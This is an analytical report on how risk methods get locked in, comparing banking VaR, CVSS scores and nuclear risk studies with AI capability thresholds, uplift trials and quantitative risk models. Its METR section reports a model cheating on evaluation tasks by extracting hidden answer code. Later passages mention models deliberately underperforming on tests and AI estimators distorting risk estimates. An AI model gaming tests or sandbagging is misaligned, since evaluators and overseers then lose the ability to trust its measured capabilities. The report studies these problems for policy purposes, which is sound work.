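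Both authorities worried that banks subject to the new rules would need more capital than foreign rivals, a disadvantage that retraining and new software would not remove. Neither defended VaR as the better measure. Arthur's model, in which each user gains from following the others, fits the first decade of VaR fairly well, but the delays since 2013 look more like a coordination problem between governments. A better method can face opposition because its results are stricter, even when nobody disputes its accuracy.

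Two facts complicate the view that banks were stuck with a bad measure. Supervisors added so many other charges to VaR that it no longer determined most of the capital at some banks. *The VAR-centric models that never were*, a Risk.net article, calculates that residual charges, mostly for risks that the models miss, made up 61.9 percent of the total from JP Morgan's internal models approach and 57.7 percent at Citi. Expected shortfall is better in principle but hard to estimate, because it depends on the rarest observations. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it for the banks they studied and found that it was imprecise during the crisis and understated the average loss on the worst days.

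### Software security: a severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Experts working for a US government advisory council released the first version in 2005, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has maintained it since. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account or a victim who clicks on something, and how badly an attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data. A formula turns the answers into the base score.

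Under version 3.1, a flaw scores 9.8, which counts as critical, if anyone can exploit it over the internet without an account or any help from the victim and gain full control of a system. If the victim has to click on a link, the score drops to 8.8, which counts as high. The base score doesn't take into account whether criminals are using the flaw or are likely to. Yet organisations with thousands of flaws to fix wanted to know which to fix first, and almost every flaw had a score.

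Two sets of rules required organizations to fix flaws according to their CVSS scores. The payment card industry requires merchants and others who handle card data to pass regular external scans, and a system fails if it has a flaw with a base score of 4.0 or more. Some flaws cause a failure whatever their score, while flaws that only let an attacker knock a service offline don't count. In April 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Binding Operational Directive 19-02*, which gave civilian federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high ones, with both ratings based on CVSS scores.

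By then researchers had already tested the score against real attacks. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Allodi and Massacci (2014) compared flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that had not been exploited, much as medical researchers compare patients with similar healthy people. They found that fixing flaws because they had high scores reduced risk no more than picking flaws at random. Choosing flaws whose exploits were for sale on criminal markets worked much better. In *Towards Improving CVSS*, Spring and colleagues (2018) added that the system's designers had never justified the formula, and that users were treating a measure of technical severity as a measure of risk. FIRST stressed in its own 2019 guidance that CVSS measures severity and not risk.

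CVSS scores were also inconsistent. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use the system to score descriptions of common types of flaw. Participants disagreed about several of the scoring questions, even for some of the most widespread types. When 59 of them later scored the same flaws again, 68 percent gave a different severity rating than before. Under deadlines like those of 2019, changing one's mind about whether the victim has to click could double the time allowed for a repair. Most participants knew about the weaknesses and still found the system useful, which is reasonable if the scores serve as a rough common language, but less so if they serve as a pass mark.

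CISA changed course in November 2021 with *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*, which created a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. A flaw qualifies only if there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it and a clear way to fix it. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix newly identified flaws on the list and six months to fix those identified before 2021. CISA explained that attackers had exploited fewer than 4 percent of known flaws, and that serious attacks had often combined several flaws with severity scores well below critical.

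The shift came about two and a half years after the 2019 directive and seven years after Allodi and Massacci's study. It was much quicker than the banking reform, probably in part because of how the rule was structured. One agency could issue a new directive without negotiating with other countries, and it could observe the outcome it cared about, exploitation, within weeks or months. Agencies also didn't have to rebuild anything to use the list. Even so, CISA kept the older deadlines alongside the catalogue, and the card industry kept its threshold of 4.0.

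A list of exploited flaws has its own weakness, because a flaw is added only after someone has been attacked. This is often tolerable in software, where an attack on one organisation can warn thousands of others in time. For a method meant to prevent a single catastrophe, this evidence would arrive too late.

### Nuclear power: the method that regulators distrusted

American reactor licensing in the early 1970s was deterministic. Engineers specified a set of severe accidents, above all the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe, and designers had to show that the plant could survive them. Nobody had to estimate how likely the accidents were. A team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT tried to estimate those likelihoods for the federal government in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

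The team started from possible first failures, such as a leak, and drew an event tree for each, with branches for whether the emergency cooling starts, whether the containment holds, and so on. For each safety system it also drew a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to broken pumps, closed valves and human mistakes. Large reactor accidents were almost unknown, but pumps and valves broke often enough to supply data. Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gave a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year that a core would melt. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with other hazards, and put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with about 1 in 2 million for lightning.

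Multiplying failure probabilities can give a badly wrong result if the failures have a common cause. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If a maintenance crew also leaves the valves of both pumps closed 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the original estimate, even if the 1 in 100 figure is right for each pump.

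The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group's *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (1978) criticised the study's statistics and its treatment of common causes, and said it was so hard to follow that outsiders could scarcely check it. The reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were confident that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. They also called the executive summary a poor description of the report. But they thought the basic method was sound and that the NRC should use it more widely. They said the agency's priorities didn't adequately reflect how heavily small leaks, minor disturbances in operation and human errors contributed to risk.

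In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. Ten weeks later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and coolant escaped through it. The leak was small, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The valves on the backup feedwater lines had also been left closed after maintenance, though this turned out to matter less.

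Both major official inquiries into the accident recommended greater use of probabilistic methods, but the NRC adopted these methods slowly. In 1986 it set safety goals, including that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of accidental death. In 1988 it asked every operator to check its plant for weaknesses to severe accidents, and most used probabilistic analysis. By 1990 its staff had finished a far more careful study of five plants, with explicit ranges of uncertainty. The *Policy Statement on the Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (1995) committed the agency to greater use of these methods in all regulatory matters, as far as the state of the art allowed, alongside the deterministic rules.

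Rejection may therefore have done more harm than lock-in would have. If the NRC had acted in 1975 on the study's findings about small leaks and operators' mistakes, it might have changed training and control rooms in time. The withdrawal can't have done much harm, since ten weeks was too short to change anything at a working plant and the agency had disowned only a summary and a number, not the method. Neglecting the study's detailed findings for the previous four years did more damage. But if licences had depended on the figure of 1 in 20,000, operators would have had a reason to defend it, and the improved studies of the 1980s might have met more resistance.

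Lock-in arguably happened here too, but with the older method. Inspectors, designers and lawyers had built their work around large pipe breaks, and they kept focusing on them after better information about the likely accidents appeared. A regulator who refuses to adopt an unproven method keeps using the existing one, which may be worse.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine fixed safety requirements with probabilistic estimates. They recommend the same combination for AI, where risk models already use event trees and fault trees from nuclear practice.

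### What three chosen cases can show

The cases make several mechanisms more believable. Supervisors may adopt the measure an industry prefers because the industry asks for it. A model can pass its tests for years because nothing has happened that would reveal its flaws. Regulators who find a fault often add a second measure and keep the first, which is easier than replacing it but makes the system more complicated. The time scales range from two and a half years for the federal patching rules to thirteen years for the first major overhaul of the 1996 banking rules.

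These three cases can't show how often lock-in happens. They are well known because something went wrong, and people rarely write histories of early standards that engineers quietly revised or that were right the first time. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a list of risk methods that regulators adopted early, chosen without regard to how they fared, and would have to trace what happened to each. Three cases are also too few to separate the causes. The patching rules changed faster than the banking rules, but the two also differed in the number of governments involved, the money at stake and the quality of the evidence.

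AI systems change much faster than those in the three industries, which makes the comparison more worrying in some respects and less in others. The Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models in 2026, and a method that suited that year's models could be useless long before 2039, thirteen years later. Rapid change may also help, because a company that has to redo its tests for every new model has less old equipment to protect.

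Observed losses are the harder problem. Banks could compare each day's forecast with the next day's result, about 250 times a year, and still misjudged their models until the crisis. Security agencies could watch which flaws attackers used. Reactor engineers had few accidents to study but many pump failures. AI has no comparable record. Touzet and colleagues add that outsiders have limited access to the models and that developers can't fully explain how their systems work internally. The single-step trials with novices that Jackson and colleagues suggest would be the nearest equivalent of pump data. They could reveal a bad estimate before a disaster occurs, but, as with the two backup pumps, accurate estimates for each step don't guarantee an accurate estimate for the whole.

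## What trials and measurements say about capability thresholds

A capability threshold is based on the reasoning that a test score reflects a model's real capability, that this capability gives users uplift, and that the uplift leads to harm. Suppose a company adds safeguards once a model answers more virology questions correctly than trained virologists do. That rule makes sense if models with such scores really can solve virology problems, if an untrained person can use the model's answers to do laboratory work, and if having more people who can do that work leads to more outbreaks. The rule can fail if any of these assumptions is wrong, even if the company ran the test carefully.

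Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, analyses Anthropic's first safety framework as a measurement model. Such models are used to infer something unobservable, here catastrophic risk, from observable evidence such as test results. Social scientists judge them by their validity and their reliability (whether different assessors would reach the same answer).

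### From score to capability

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, measures a model's "50 percent time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR got three very different estimates from one set of test data for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated on METR's software tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts (METR 2026).

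| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It believes the wording of instructions can also affect the rate.

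How testers count cheating matters because a cheated task reveals little about whether the model could have done it honestly. If a model solves three tasks out of ten, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate is 30 percent when cheating counts as failure, 70 percent when it counts as success, and 50 percent when the tester discards the cheated tasks. But discarding them left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

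If official guidance had set a threshold at 40 hours, whether Sol crossed it would have depended only on the counting rule. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. That is a reasonable way to reach a judgement, but another assessor could not reproduce it from a test score alone. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

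Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, collected evidence that smaller choices, such as how questions are phrased and how a test is structured, can also change results substantially. One benchmark gave noisy results over ten runs even with the same phrasing and structure. They proposed standards for sample sizes, statistical power and the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities, but warned that rigid standards could do harm in such a fast-changing field. A detailed standard written in 2024 might well have had no rule for a model that cheats on a large share of its tasks.

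Biology benchmarks have a different problem, because models now score too well on them. In a test of practical virology troubleshooting, PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1 percent in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6 percent, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. When models scored below experts, a company could use the result to help rule out danger, since a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help in the laboratory. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because the model may know the answers without being able to get a beginner through the work.

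### From capability to uplift

Between June and August 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether beginners could do that work with AI help (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

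The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The team counted three of these as the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety classifiers. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them, and the team had registered its main outcome in advance.

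Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group did somewhat better at cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent, and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The team then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model it had not planned beforehand, and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with anything from AI reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

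The main result does not prove that AI gave no uplift, because so few people finished that the trial lost much of its power to detect a difference. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would be a rise from the internet group's 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. A standard calculation suggests that about 320 people per group, four times as many as in the trial, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

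Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the benchmark scores. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, but uploading more images did not predict success at cell culture, and neither did using the models more.

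Results differ for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The models were of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

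Whether those models meet a threshold of "substantial help to a novice" could therefore depend on whether the assessor measured help with a problem on paper or at the bench. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. A better interface or more practice might raise uplift without any change in the model, so a threshold based only on the model would not capture the increase.

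#### Trials and release dates

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best evidence on this step covers models that developers have since replaced. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to one of its organisers in a post published by METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

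The post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmark tests that companies run on each model. This works only if a company can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams design something new would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established protocol to judge their work against.

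### From uplift to harm

Even a perfect trial would leave out most of what determines harm. Someone has to want to cause it, obtain the materials, complete the project and escape detection, and the amount of harm then depends on how quickly others respond. The invented figures below illustrate how much these factors matter when the AI model's effect on skill stays the same.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes a year |
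|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 2 | 1% | 0.02 |
| AI doubles the chance | 2 | 2% | 0.04 |
| AI doubles it, but screening of orders stops three in four | 2 | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| AI doubles it and more people try | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |

Uplift is twofold in each of the last three rows, but expected successes differ by a factor of 20. A capability test can't measure the other numbers behind this difference, because they describe people and institutions rather than the model. Quantified scenario models use expert estimates for them.

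Seth Donoughe, one of the scientists behind the virology test, told TIME that a lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts to make bioweapons failed. But we can infer little from those failures about how many more people would try if the work became easier.

Defences can also change while AI models stay the same. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, warn that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop weapons, and recommend layering several, from restricted access and screening of precursor materials to deterrence, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The same article reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. If such efforts succeed, a given level of AI capability will become less dangerous, and a fixed threshold will not account for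 that change.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed opinions on how uplift affects the risk of harm. It asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records, how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median answer was 0.3 percent. Asked to imagine a new trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, they raised the median to 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in the completion rate thus roughly doubled the estimated risk. The risk estimate may have risen less than the completion rate partly because the survey's definition of an outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices.

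The disagreement between respondents was far larger than the effect of uplift. In the initial survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold gap. The respondents had expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed in the real trial, but 5.2 percent did. Learning the result lowered their median risk estimate only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They treated novices' laboratory skill as one of many considerations relevant to the danger.

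### How developers decide under doubt

Developers have had to make threshold decisions without good evidence on most of these questions. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is rated "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025 the company gave that rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web, and switched on the corresponding safeguards. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. The laboratory trial had started three weeks earlier, and its results did not come out until the following February.

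Two months earlier, Anthropic had also treated an unclear result as if its model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed the threshold. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of uplift that calls for them.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that the model did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic reached the same conclusions on both thresholds for Claude Opus 5. It thus kept a doubtful case below the CB-2 threshold, although doubt about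 CB-1 had led it to apply the stricter treatment.

The wording of the CB-2 threshold had also changed that year. It had described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised version requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording is more specific, but it also sounds harder to meet, and a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers might have come closer to the threshold under the old wording. An outsider can't tell from the verdicts alone how much the rewording mattered.

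If a regulator had written the earlier CB-2 wording into guidance, Anthropic couldn't have changed it alone, whether the change was an improvement or merely convenient for the company. Anthropic was already relying somewhat less on thresholds before it reworded CB-2. Its February 2026 policy put less emphasis on whether a model passes or fails and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

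Precautionary ratings can also persist because reusing them is easy and probably safe. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. But if developers no longer need to know whether a model really gives novices much uplift, they have less reason to pay for a trial to find out, and the evidence for the threshold may stay as weak as when they adopted it.

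### The case for thresholds anyway

Thresholds are still useful. A company can set one before it trains a model, and outsiders can then check whether the company kept to it, which is much harder with an open-ended judgement made a week before launch. A test also produces a result before anyone gets hurt. Thresholds also give engineers a target date for safeguards, which can take months to build. The METR post argues that companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

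A threshold can also be set cautiously. Kasirzadeh recommends wider safety margins for higher levels of danger, and putting the burden of proof on the developer until better tests exist. The evidence such a threshold needs depends on what it triggers. Suppose a missed danger would cause a loss of 50 units, and safeguards that prevent it would cause a loss of 1. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2 percent, and a rough benchmark may be enough to establish that. If the only remedy is to withhold the model, at a loss of 20, the chance has to exceed 40 percent, which a rough benchmark probably can't establish.

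Caution also has drawbacks. Filters that block dangerous questions also block legitimate biologists, and according to the METR post, this is likely to matter more as models become more useful to science. Even a cautious threshold can miss risks if it applies to each model separately. Kasirzadeh points out that several models, each below a threshold, might together exceed it. Participants in both uplift studies could switch freely between models from competing companies.

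### Before a threshold goes into guidance

Before fixing a threshold in guidance, a regulator would need a score that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices. Two competent testers should place the same model on the same side of the threshold, even if they use different question wording or treat cheating differently. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks falls well short of that standard.

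The score would then have to predict uplift for the kind of user specified in the threshold. One trial can't show this, because researchers need to measure uplift for several models with different scores to find the score at which it becomes substantial. Hong and colleagues let participants mix models from three companies, so their result can't be matched to a single score. Trials every six months would produce about four more results in two years, though each would need far more participants than the first. A trial with novices would also provide little evidence about CB-2, which concerns the work of specialists.

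Nobody can validate the last step, from uplift to harm, in the same way, because that would require a record of catastrophes. A regulator can still ask for the assumptions about who the attackers are, how many might try, and which defences are in place. Jackson and colleagues would also assess the whole AI system, including its tools and interface, because people use the system rather than the bare model.

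The evidence so far supports thresholds as provisional triggers for safeguards that a company can later tighten or relax, but not a fixed score below which guidance declares a model acceptably safe. The one fixed number in the AI Act, an amount of training computation, helps decide which models fall under the strictest duties, not whether they are safe. Companies also set different thresholds. Guidance could require each company to publish its threshold with the counting rules, trial evidence and assumptions about defences behind it. Then, if suppliers of synthetic DNA began to screen every order, the regulator could see which assumption had changed and ask companies to reconsider their thresholds.

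## What modelling studies and expert estimates say about scenario templates and risk scores

Risk models estimate quantities that a capability threshold leaves out, such as the number of attackers and the damage they do. The two leading proposals for AI are scenario-based estimation, from the research organisation SaferAI, and a Bayesian network, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Companies could end up copying either as a scenario template, and both depend heavily on experts' guesses.

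### From a test score to yearly damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's method in six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. In their cyber example, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities. Modellers keep a few, favouring attacks that are already common and that AI seems likely to change.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Modellers then split the chance of success into steps, such as getting in and spreading through the network.
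3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, using incident reports and case studies, and ask a specialist to check the figures.
4. Pick a benchmark for each factor and rank its tasks from easy to hard.
5. Ask experts how the factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task and everything easier, but nothing harder. The experts do this for about five tasks, discuss their reasons, and revise their answers.
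6. Combine the answers by simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Many repetitions give a range of possible results.

Each run uses only one expert's answers, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about the others. Mixing experts' answers within a run would cancel out some of that pessimism and make the final range too narrow.

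The invented figures below show how modest changes multiply. The last column divides the increase among the factors using the logarithm of each change, as SaferAI's researchers do.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | × 1.2 | 22% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | × 1.25 | 27% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7% | × 1.4 | 40% |
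| Damage per success | €200,000 | €220,000 | × 1.1 | 11% |
| Expected yearly damage | €10 million | €23.1 million | × 2.31 | 100% |

A test of how much the AI model helps people break into networks would measure only the third row, which accounts for 40 percent of the increase. The risk model's predictions can also be refuted. If it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, the modellers have to explain why, whereas a forecast of "significant" uplift is consistent with almost any outcome.

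### Nine attacks and two benchmarks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They looked at 24 benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple choice or another AI model marked the answers. They kept Cybench, with 40 exercises of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws to find, exploit or repair. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, which phishing depends on.

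The team set current capability at the level of October 2025, when the best published results were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. At that level, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. Expected damage rose further when the team assumed a model that could solve the hardest tasks on both benchmarks. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. The main cause of the increase also varied by scenario, so a template built around ransomware could direct attention to the wrong factor in a data breach.

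In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. One reason was a judgement that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other was a flaw in the estimation. Murray and colleagues found that their own estimates covered a narrower range of losses with AI than without it, which can lower the average. Suppose that without AI a successful attack costs €1 million nine times in ten and €50 million the tenth time, an average of €5.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI will double the usual loss, but forgets the rare one, gives an average of €2 million. The estimated damage falls by two thirds, although the estimator believes AI makes attacks worse.

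Even careful estimators may miss rare disasters, because they state how uncertain they are about the average rather than how bad an extreme case could be. The method's developers expect it to understate risks dominated by a few enormous losses, a weakness it shares with the value-at-risk measure used by banks. They describe the cyber results as illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. A company that copied the method for a compliance report would be using it before its developers think it is ready.

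### Real and simulated experts

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. They covered a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. The scenario has ten factors, each with five benchmark tasks, so a full set of answers is 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason, in two rounds.

The experts' answers varied far more for numbers of attackers and sums of money than for probabilities. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every task, however hard. Some experts who disagreed with the group gave wide ranges, but others were just as confident as their colleagues.

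For the other eight scenarios, the team told a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. This makes the method much cheaper, and it means most of the published results come from simulated experts.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their results can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 percent away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. If all three quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) were 70 percent too low, the total would be 97 percent too low even if the probabilities were exactly right. In practice, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues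 acknowledge that the simulated results may be systematically too low.

In other tests, which Murray and colleagues summarise in the methodology paper, the language model distinguished harder Cybench tasks from easier ones and changed its estimates sensibly when the attackers or defenders became stronger. Its estimates agreed closely with those of one of two groups of human experts. Switching between two benchmarks that measure similar abilities changed its estimates of uplift by no more than 3.6 percentage points. In the cyber study, however, the language model sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI model that could solve a harder task, which makes no sense because that AI model could also solve the easier ones.

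These tests establish some consistency but not accuracy. The human groups disagreed with each other, so matching one of them is weak evidence that an estimate is right. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, since the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed and could share its blind spots or, in time, deliberately distort the estimates. They still see a case for developing simulated estimates further, because so few people understand both AI and the relevant danger. The technique's low cost could lead to its wide use before anyone establishes whether it is accurate. A company with a deadline might find five simulated specialists more convenient than nine real ones who need weeks or months.

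### What a template can hide

Suppose a scenario template divides an attack into five steps, gives each a 50 percent chance of success, and multiplies the chances. The attack succeeds 3.1 percent of the time. If AI raises each step's chance to 70 percent, the attack succeeds 16.8 percent of the time, a 5.4-fold rise.

Now suppose that attackers who have a single capability, such as writing malware that security software doesn't recognise, complete all five steps, and attackers who lack it complete none. Each step still has a 50 percent chance of success, but the whole attack now has a 50 percent chance too.

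| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative rise | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4-fold | 137 |
| One capability decides all five | 50% | 70% | 1.4-fold | 200 |

A template that wrongly assumes the steps are independent would therefore overstate AI's relative effect almost fourfold, while understating both the total risk and the number of extra successful attacks. As with the reactor's two backup pumps, estimating each step more precisely wouldn't reveal the mistake.

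Asking for the chance of each step given success in the earlier ones avoids this error. In the second row, the estimates would be 50 percent for the first step and 100 percent for the other four, which multiply to the correct total of 50 percent. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for estimates of this kind. A company would reintroduce the error if it filled in the same template with a separate test score for each step, which is easier than convening experts.

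According to the workshop paper, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling every such connection soon becomes impractical because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Sometimes the extra estimates are so uncertain that including them doesn't make the risk model more accurate.

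If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, the estimates in every scenario that relies on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would affect the estimates more than any other input, but their published method assumes that the test results are accurate.

The number of steps in a scenario can also affect the risk estimate. An expert might give a break-in a 50 percent chance but, when asked about three smaller steps, give each one 70 percent, which multiplies to about 34 percent. The first answer may have allowed for several ways in, while the three steps describe only one. Murray and colleagues weigh this loss of other routes against the benefits of detail, such as seeing which step limits attackers most. They don't adjust their own models for unlisted routes. If guidance prescribed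 a template, its level of detail could therefore change the reported risk even if experts' views of the danger stayed the same.

The list of scenarios has a similar gap. It favours attacks that have happened before, which makes estimation possible but leaves out attacks that only AI makes feasible. Murray and colleagues think this omission may be acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months. That reasoning would not apply to a scenario template that stays in use for years.

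### Networks that include the defenders

Berkeley researchers Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) start from the level of danger that society shouldn't accept. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, they argue that many existing cyber thresholds rely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little supporting evidence. They propose using Bayesian networks to combine evidence about AI models with evidence about the world, and illustrate the idea with phishing. They don't propose a single definitive threshold.

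In a small invented network, for example, the chance of phishing losses above €1 billion a year depends on whether the AI model can write convincing personal messages and whether most companies have strong email filters. Suppose a regulator considers such losses intolerable and requires a company to pause deployment if the chance of them exceeds 20 percent.

| | Most companies lack strong filters | Most companies have them |
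|---|---|---|
| Model can't write convincing messages | 10% | 2% |
| Model can write them | 40% | 10% |

Before any testing, the assessors think there is a 60 percent chance that the model has the ability and a 50 percent chance that most companies have filters. Weighting the four cells by these probabilities gives an overall chance of 17.4 percent, so deployment may go ahead. A test then shows that the model has the ability, so only the bottom row still applies. The overall chance rises to 25 percent, and the company must pause. Later, a survey finds that most companies have strong filters. The chance falls to 10 percent, and deployment may resume. A threshold based on writing ability alone would have kept the pause in place.

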